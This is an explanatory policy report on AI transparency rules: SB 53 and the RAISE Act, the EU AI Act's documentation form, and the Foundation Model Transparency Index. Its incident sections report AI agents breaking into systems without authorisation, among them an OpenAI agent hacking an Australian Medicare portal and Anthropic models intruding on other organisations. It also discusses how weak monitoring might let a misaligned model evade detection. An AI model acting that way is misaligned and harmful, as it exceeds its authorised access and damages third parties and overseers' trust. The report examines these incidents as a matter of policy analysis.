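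Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

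Congress could override both with a federal law. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because of how much state law it would have pre-empted. The effect on transparency would depend on whether a federal law kept the duty to report on internal use or covered only released models.

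### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to have others help develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore train a frontier model in January and have its staff use it all year to write code and run experiments, without ever having to publish a release report.

On July 15, 2026, the date that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, the company used its most capable model only internally. Anthropic called it Model 2 and rated it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic discussed it in that report, which it writes under its own safety policy.

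A rule that takes effect at release made more sense when companies developed models mainly to sell access to them, because customers were the first people a model could harm. Developers now use internal models as agents that run programs and search the web. These agents may work on the company's own code, including code for training later models, and may lack the safeguards added before release. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, assessed such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It could do this because all four companies agreed to take part.

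The confidential summaries narrow the gap somewhat. A state office should learn how large developers assess the catastrophic risk from their internal models, including models the public has never heard of. But the company writes the summary and can propose its own schedule, and the Act does not list what a summary must contain or require it to name each model. The summary also covers only catastrophic risk, so an agent that breaks into one organisation's server without causing mass harm might never appear in it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The annual reports that the emergency office must produce from 2027 will cover incidents, in aggregated and anonymised form. The public may therefore never learn that a model described in one of these summaries exists.

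### What METR saw in the private version

Anthropic wrote two versions of its August 2026 risk report, one of them private. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the company's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The three outside reviewers worked only from the private version and formed a different picture of some of the evidence.

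Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

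A reader of the public version might also have concluded that the risk was low, but relied too heavily on the monitoring. That mistake would matter more with each new model. If the risk is low because the model's capability is low, that reason for reassurance goes away as capability grows, whereas good monitoring might keep working for a while.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report differed in emphasis on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research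 considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that more than two seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could equally mean 1.3 or 1.97, and someone deciding how urgently to act would want to know which.

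Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. That right is useful because it lets readers know when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see. A company that can veto a review can withhold that information too.

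Sharing records with an outsider can also reveal things the company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

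### The Medicare portal

An agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into an Australian government website on June 19, 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

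OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It reported that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

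OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where no one noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for another four days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

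Under SB 53, the Australian government would probably not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner. The Act requires companies to report four kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Nothing reported about the breach clearly fits any of these.

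Even if the incident had counted, the deadline would have run from discovery, so OpenAI would not have missed it by failing to notice the breach for weeks. If OpenAI discovered the incident on August 12, California's 15-day limit would have expired on August 27 and New York's 72-hour limit around August 15. Either report would have gone to an American state office, and neither law gives the owner of the damaged system a right to be notified. A duty to notify that owner promptly, whatever the scale of the harm, would have helped Australia more than a faster report to California.

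### The case for confidentiality

Companies and governments have three main reasons for keeping this kind of information from the public: security, trade secrets and candour.

The security argument is strong for technical details. A description of what a company's monitoring misses could help an attacker, or perhaps a misaligned model that reads it, avoid detection. That may well justify withholding the examples that Jurkovic and colleagues read, but it does not justify leaving the public with too favourable a view of the monitoring, since METR could say without publishing the examples that the monitoring looked weaker. In the Medicare case, announcing an unrepaired flaw publicly would have been reckless, but Services Australia needed to know about the flaw to repair it. OpenAI eventually sent a private email, which it could have done in August.

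Trade secrets are a weaker explanation. Competitors might want to know how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, yet METR published the figure of 1.97 from a review that Anthropic could redact, so Anthropic apparently did not consider it too valuable to release. OpenAI described how its agent got into the portal without revealing how it had built the model, so protecting the model's design is a poor explanation for the delay. The British policy on suppliers similarly lets departments describe a tool's purpose and effects without publishing its full design.

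The strongest argument against making companies publish everything is that staff who expect journalists and plaintiffs to read their reports may write less frankly, or not put their doubts in writing at all. Anthropic was franker about the speed-up in the private version of its report than in the public one. If the law had required it to publish everything, it might have written only the cautious version, and METR would have had less to correct.

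A company's frank documents help outsiders only if someone outside the company reads them and can report when the public account is misleading. METR had that role in autumn 2026 because Anthropic invited it. California law requires companies to send summaries to the state's emergency office, but the companies write these summaries themselves, and the Act does not require anyone independent to compare them with the underlying records.

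## What the EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document, and for whom

The European Union's AI Act lists what a company must document about a general-purpose AI model and entitles different readers to different parts of that information, whereas California lets companies decide what goes into their confidential summaries. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of product. The scorer behind the loan refusal is not general-purpose because it does only one job, but a bank's tool for drafting refusal letters might well run on a general-purpose model.

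### Article 53 and its annexes

Under *Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

1. write technical documentation, keep it up to date and supply it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and to the national authorities that supervise most other AI systems;
2. give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
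3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
4. publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

*Annex XI* of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum that providers must document for authorities. It covers the model's intended tasks, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned it, and the computing power and energy used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

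*Annex XII* sets the minimum information that a model's developer must give downstream providers. They get much the same basic description as authorities do, the type and origin of the training data, and practical details such as the longest input the model accepts and the software it works with. The minimum does not include the computing power, the energy use or the reasons for design choices. The developer may protect its trade secrets in what it gives downstream providers. Authorities can receive trade secrets but must keep them confidential.

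The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A model that never leaves the laboratory may therefore need no Annex XI file, much as it needs no release report in California. The EU does have one advantage, which is that the European Commission may know of a model before the public does. According to the Commission's page of answers for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced.

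Providers that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the American law firm WSGR.

### What the form gives to whom

The annexes list what companies must document but, under most headings, don't specify how much detail to give. A voluntary code, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, specifies much of this. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and later confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency rules.

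The Code comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Each item has three boxes, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and a cross in a box means that party may have the information.

Developers must give downstream providers the documentation intended for them without waiting for a request, but authorities receive theirs only on request. The AI Office makes requests on behalf of national authorities. It must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only the items strictly necessary for its task. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, downstream providers can ask for further information if they need it to understand the model or comply with the law, and signatories should normally reply within 14 days.

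When a model goes on sale, a start-up that builds on it may therefore hold more of the form than the AI Office does. This limits the number of copies of sensitive information, but it also means the AI Office cannot spot gaps in a file or compare different companies' files until it has a reason to ask.

**Model type.** All three audiences get a general description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words. The form's example is "a transformer architecture", the design behind most large language models. An answer that short would not distinguish one leading chatbot from another, and neither would the OECD's three labels. Authorities can also get 100 words on design, 400 on the training process and 200 on why the company made its main choices.

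The AI Office can get a model's number of parameters to two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers get one of eight ranges, such as 15 to 50 billion. The top range is "more than one trillion", so a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with ten trillion would be listed in the same range.

The ranges are hard to reconcile with the annexes, which both list the "number of parameters". A company could argue that a range is information about the number, or that the exact figure is a trade secret. The Commission has also accepted the Code as adequate. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act and cannot amend it, so a downstream provider that needed the exact figure would have a reasonable case for demanding it.

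Authorities get a link to the model's licence or can ask for a copy, while downstream providers get the licence's category. The form describes three categories: free and open-source licences, less permissive licences that restrict some uses, and proprietary licences. A separate item lists anything else the company makes available, such as training data or the code for training and evaluation. The form can therefore describe a model with public weights and secret data, which the OECD's checklist could not. The list goes to the AI Office and downstream providers but not to national authorities.

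A company that makes its model by modifying someone else's must name the original model to all three audiences. The company has to document only its modification, so a reader who wants to know about the original training data needs the name to know which developer to ask.

**Management.** Under "distribution channels", the company tells authorities how it supplies the model and what access customers get, from the weights themselves to a "black-box" service that only returns answers. It tells downstream providers which channels are open to them and what hardware they need ("N/A" if the model is available only over the internet). Both can therefore work out whether a customer could run the model on its own hardware. The form has no line for how much notice customers get of an update or how long an old version stays available. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years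 after the model goes on the market, but they do not promise to keep the old models. A bank that wanted to re-run a refusal from March could look up the provider's documentation for the March version but might be unable to run that version.

**Understanding outputs.** On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies the law partly by pointing out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant was treated unfairly. The form has no line for explaining decisions and no column for users or the public. This is partly reasonable, because a developer cannot explain in advance a decision that a bank will make about a customer, and Article 86 of the Act deals with such decisions. But whoever has to explain the decision may need help from the developer, such as a description of which explanation methods work on the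 model, and the form does not provide for that either.

The form's least defensible omission is that it has no line for test results or known weaknesses. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, and developers to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's limitations. Providers of systemic-risk models report their evaluations under the Code's safety chapter. For any other model, downstream providers will learn what the developer intends it to do, but will have to ask how often it makes errors.

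### An invented model on the form

Suppose a company in Ghent sells Quillon 2, a language model with 34 billion parameters that it trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Customers can use it only over the internet. By the rule of thumb applied above to California's threshold, training took about

6 × (3.4 × 10¹⁰) × (8.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

A software firm builds Quillon 2 into a tool that drafts letters for banks, which makes the firm a downstream provider. If the authorities asked for everything the form allows, the three audiences would hold the following:

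| Item | AI Office | National authority | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "Transformer that generates text" | Same | Same |
| Parameters | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion |
| Amount of training data | 8.2 × 10¹² tokens | 8 × 10¹² tokens | Nothing |
| Training computation | 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Nothing |
| Training time | 60 days, or 50,000 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
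| Types of data source | Web crawling, synthetic data | Same | Same |
| How the company obtained and chose the data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
| Licence | Link to the full terms | Same | "Proprietary" |
| Other assets available | Evaluation code | Nothing | Evaluation code |
| Software needed to use it | Nothing | Nothing | About 100 words |
| Why it produced a given sentence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

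The AI Office receives more precise figures, which it can check against one another. Performing 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 50,000 chip-days requires each chip to average about 390 trillion operations a second. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, that would be roughly 40% of their advertised peak, which is believable for a large training run. If the company had reported 5,000 chip-days instead, each chip would have had to run at about four times its peak, and the Office would know that something was wrong.

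A national authority can do a cruder check of the reported compute. Training a model with 15 to 50 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens should take between 0.7 and 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a reported 10²⁴ is plausible, but 10²⁶ would not be. The software firm cannot do this check because it has only one of the figures. It probably cares more about whether the reasons Quillon 2 gives for refusing loans are made up, which it will have to test for itself or ask about.

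The bank that buys the letter-writing tool is a deployer. It receives no information under the form and relies on what the software firm passes on. The bank's customer may not know that Quillon 2 exists.

National authorities may not ask for much documentation yet. The Code's main example of why they might ask is to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. The Act treats credit scoring, for example, as high-risk, but the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

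### The public summary of training content

The public is entitled to one document about Quillon 2, the summary of its training content. Companies must write this summary using a template that the Commission adopted in July 2025. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, an announcement by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, describes the summary as an overview of the data that lists the main collections. Companies that took data from the web must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the British law firm Pinsent Masons.

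The summary's main readers are likely to be copyright holders. The European Commission (2026) says that the summary and the provider's copyright policy should support compliance with copyright law. A newspaper that had refused to let others mine its articles, and then found its website on Quillon 2's list, would have grounds to ask whether the company had respected that refusal. The list would not show which articles the company used, and it might omit a small publisher even if the company had copied that publisher's whole archive.

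Developers have been slow to comply. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). By then, the summary had been compulsory for new models for over seven months, but the Office did not yet have the power to enforce the requirement.

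### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained that power on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the Office's tools build on one another. The Office can request documents and other information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including source code. It can then order a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

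Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. For Google's parent, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

In a formal request under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for any information beyond the form that it needs to assess compliance. It must set a deadline and warn the company of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

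The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. But it sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information", but considers them more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

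Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions from the European Commission. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said these included companies that had not published the training summary. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

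The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's security incidents. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had also carried out intrusions. The Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The form covers little of this information, as it describes a model as its developer built it and not what the model has done.

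No decision or fine had followed by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

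*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Objections and replies

Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that companies have long complained that the EU's digital rules are too burdensome. The form itself is weak evidence for this. Its recommended lengths for fifteen written answers add up to about 3,000 words, and most of the rest is boxes, links and numbers. A company that has used 50,000 chip-days over 60 days to train a model can manage 3,000 words. The burden is heavier for a company that never recorded where its data came from, or that must answer questions from hundreds of downstream providers within 14 days. Companies can also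 reduce the burden by signing the Code. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests and will have to give more detail.

The objection about trade secrets is stronger, but it applies more to some documents than to others. The EU protects the form by keeping it confidential, limiting requests to what is necessary, and accepting ranges in place of exact figures. None of these measures protects the public summary, which competitors can read as easily as copyright owners. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes developers as increasingly reluctant to reveal their training data while copyright owners press for more. A list of the largest websites seems a fair compromise, because it would tell a competitor little about how a company filtered and mixed its data, which is probably the more valuable secret. A company that fears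 lawsuits may still object to the list, but that is hardly a reason for the law to exempt the company from publishing it.

The Act's scope is also disputed. It exempts research, and the summer's incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned this. If the experts are right, the EU could demand detailed documentation of a model that a company sells but have little say over how the company tests the next one.

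Critics on the other side think the EU relies too heavily on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Checking the arithmetic on Quillon 2, for example, would catch a careless error, but a company that wanted to understate its training computation could lower the reported chip-days and tokens to match. To detect this, the Office would need records from the data centre or staff who could examine the model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in June 2026 that 40 people in the Office worked on AI safety. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

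## What developers publish by choice: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most of the documentation the EU requires from developers goes to regulators and business customers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a group of academic researchers since 2023, scores developers on what they tell the public, little of which any law requires. A "foundation model" is roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 41 out of 100 in the third edition, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford University announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Companies are probably publishing less about training, but the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much less.

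### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

One indicator reads, "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" The researchers list six main methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create it, and generating it with other models. To get the point, a company has to make clear which of these it uses. In the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, IBM names four methods and gets the point. In CRFM's *OpenAI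 Transparency Report*, OpenAI writes that its o3 model learned from public information on the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It gets a zero because the exact methods are unclear.

The zero is strict but fair, because OpenAI does not specify whether it used ready-made public datasets or whether "generate" covers text produced by other models. OpenAI earns a point two indicators later for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

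Another indicator reads, "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?" A company must give the number of operations to at least one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated it. IBM multiplied the chip-hours it used by the average number of operations a chip performed in an hour:

832,102 × (6.8 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations.

IBM got the point. OpenAI disclosed nothing and got a zero.

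For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model, addressing every indicator. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, because an index without Anthropic, DeepSeek or xAI would have had large gaps. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no score.

An AI agent helped with the six compiled reports. On average, it found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, but overlooked information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant.

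Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then had a week to send a first response, and many followed up with emails and meetings. The companies corrected or added to about 19 answers each, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

### The December 2025 scores

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, came second with 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs third. xAI shared last place with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. These are the full results, from Wan and colleagues and from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025):

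| Company | Score | Change since 2024 | Weights released? | Customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | No | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | No | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | No | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | No | Businesses | Company |
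| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | No | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Yes | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Yes | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Yes | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | No | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | No | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | No | Both | Researchers |

The weights column refers only to the model the researchers scored. The customers column depends on whether a company offers a consumer app, an interface that lets other firms' software use the model, or both.

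### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two years covered different sets of companies and used different tests. The four newcomers average under 22 points. The nine companies that took part in both years lost only five or six points on average. Two of their scores rose and seven fell, including Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18.

The 2025 index scored even those nine on a largely changed set of indicators, of which 55 are new, 36 are reworked versions of old ones and only nine are unchanged. Some of the reworked indicators are deliberately harder. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but it must now list the ones it specifically aimed for in the later stages of training. A company that published exactly as much as before could therefore have lost points.

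The researchers also score only one flagship model per company, and the flagship can change. Mistral's 2024 answers described Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. In 2025, the researchers scored Medium 3, a proprietary model, and Mistral did not write its own report. Mistral's score for training data, computing power and other inputs fell from 15 points to zero.

For a like-for-like comparison, Wan and colleagues looked at how the same companies had answered the nine unchanged indicators. They give examples of lost information but no overall score:

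- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- Meta went from giving the number and type of its chips to giving only the type and the total hours.

These companies did become less open on those points, but a few chosen examples cannot show how common such losses were.

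Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *What Carries Forward?*, which applies 24 of the 2025 indicators unchanged to 41 releases from 17 model families. The paper covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases from the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Meta's Llama models went from 10 points to 6 and then 8. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

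Some of that decline may come from the method. Ul Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, so developers of older models had more time to publish them. They also gave a new model no credit for an old document unless the developer said it still applied. All 41 releases have public weights, so the results do not cover models such as OpenAI's o3. Still, the indicators stayed the same, and falls outnumbered rises by almost two to one.

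The improvement the year before also calls for caution. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. But 2024 was also the first year in which companies wrote their own reports, and much of the rise came from information they published there for the first time.

### What companies publish least

Companies disclose the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or rebuild it. They earned 15% of the available points on this topic, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. They also scored low on how people use the model after release (25%), computing power (26%) and impact (29%), which covers the products and customers that rely on the model. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship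 model. Ten companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building theirs.

Companies did best on safeguards for products built on their models (75%), the release process (69%) and the rules for acceptable use (69%). All 13 publish terms of use and a log of changes. Both benefit the companies, since terms of use help them defend themselves in court and a change log helps their customers keep their software working.

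Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four had published tests of the risks by the time of release. None adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score well on abilities it lacks, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the published results.

Wan and colleagues attribute the secrecy about data and computing power partly to copyright lawsuits and competition. But IBM earned all 34 points on what goes into a model, and they conclude that much depends on what a company chooses to do. IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing, though. The company says its model cost about $10 million, and the training took less than 1% of the computation that makes a model "frontier" under California's SB 53. Wan and colleagues also observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought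 to have used the most computation.

Five of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. All five finished between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. The researchers also expect scores on training data to improve as companies publish the summaries that EU law now requires.

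### Open weights, business customers and self-written reports

The five companies that released their model's weights average 50 points, and the other eight average 35. Much of this gap is due to IBM. Without it, the open-weight average falls to 39. The median score is 32 for open-weight developers (DeepSeek's score) and 37 for closed developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which make some of the best-known open-weight models, average only 30.

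Developers who release a model's weights also earn some points almost automatically. One indicator covers the release itself, and another covers a detailed description of the model's architecture, which a published configuration file is enough to satisfy.

Ul Islam and Zaman found a much wider gap between models released with weights alone and models released with substantial training code and data as well. The first group averaged 5 points out of 24 and the second averaged 16, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. Ul Islam and Zaman point out that the comparison is partly circular, because publishing code and data both puts a model in the second group and earns it points.

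Business-facing companies average 68 points, compared with 23 for the two consumer companies and 30 for those that serve both markets. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes transparency as one of the selling points of the company's Granite models. But Amazon scored only 39, and one company that declined to take part argued that such transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused firms.

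Companies that wrote their own reports score 54 on average, and those whose reports the researchers compiled score 25. All four business-facing companies wrote their own, which may explain part of their lead. It can't explain all of it, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and average 36.

A company that writes its own report can include facts that no outsider could have found. For 59% of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Wan and colleagues also consider whether these companies score higher because they are more open in general. They checked six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether the company has released its model's weights. The companies that wrote reports did better on these too, averaging 4.6 points compared with 3.5 for the others. Both explanations therefore seem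 partly right, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so writing a report probably helps a great deal.

The public benefits when a company reveals something new in its report, but these disclosures make xAI's score of 14 and Google's score of 41 hard to compare. The share of companies that submitted reports when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

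### What a point is worth

A company can earn points without revealing much. IBM earned five points by stating that it does not train on data from its customers' use of its products and that it acquired no new data made by people. The second statement earned three of those points, including one for how a company pays and protects its data workers. IBM also earned the point on payments for licensed data by stating that it pays three suppliers a licence fee and that its contract with a fourth forbids it to say more.

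After talking to companies, Wan and colleagues decided to give a developer the point if it lacks the information but explains who holds it, and generally also if a contract forbids disclosure. The first exception is reasonable when, for example, only a cloud provider knows how much energy a training run used. The second is less convincing, because a developer can agree to a secrecy clause and still get the point.

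A useful disclosure can also receive no points. Meta published its computation budget for pretraining Llama 3.1, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but Ul Islam and Zaman gave the disclosure a zero because Meta had not explained how it measured or estimated the figure. Most people studying AI companies would learn more from that figure than from knowing that IBM pays to license data. Ul Islam and Zaman acknowledge that the scores do not directly measure how useful a document is.

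Nor does a point mean that an answer is correct. Some of IBM's figures hold up well. Its model has 8 billion weights and learned from 12 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations,

within about 2% of IBM's own estimate. But IBM also reports that it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days. If the chips had run throughout, they would have used 2.2 million chip-hours, not the 832,102 that IBM reports. They may have been idle or doing other work for much of that time, but IBM's answers don't explain the difference, and it earned both points. These answers also describe Granite 3.0, although the index lists the model as Granite 3.3. Outsiders can find such problems only because IBM published so many figures, and they have no comparable way to check a company that published none.

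The researchers give companies a sample answer for each indicator, and IBM's answers closely follow the samples. Wan and colleagues say the samples made answers more standard across companies, but the samples may also make it easier to learn how to score well. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores. Readers who doubt this can re-score the answers themselves, because the reports include the reason for each score.

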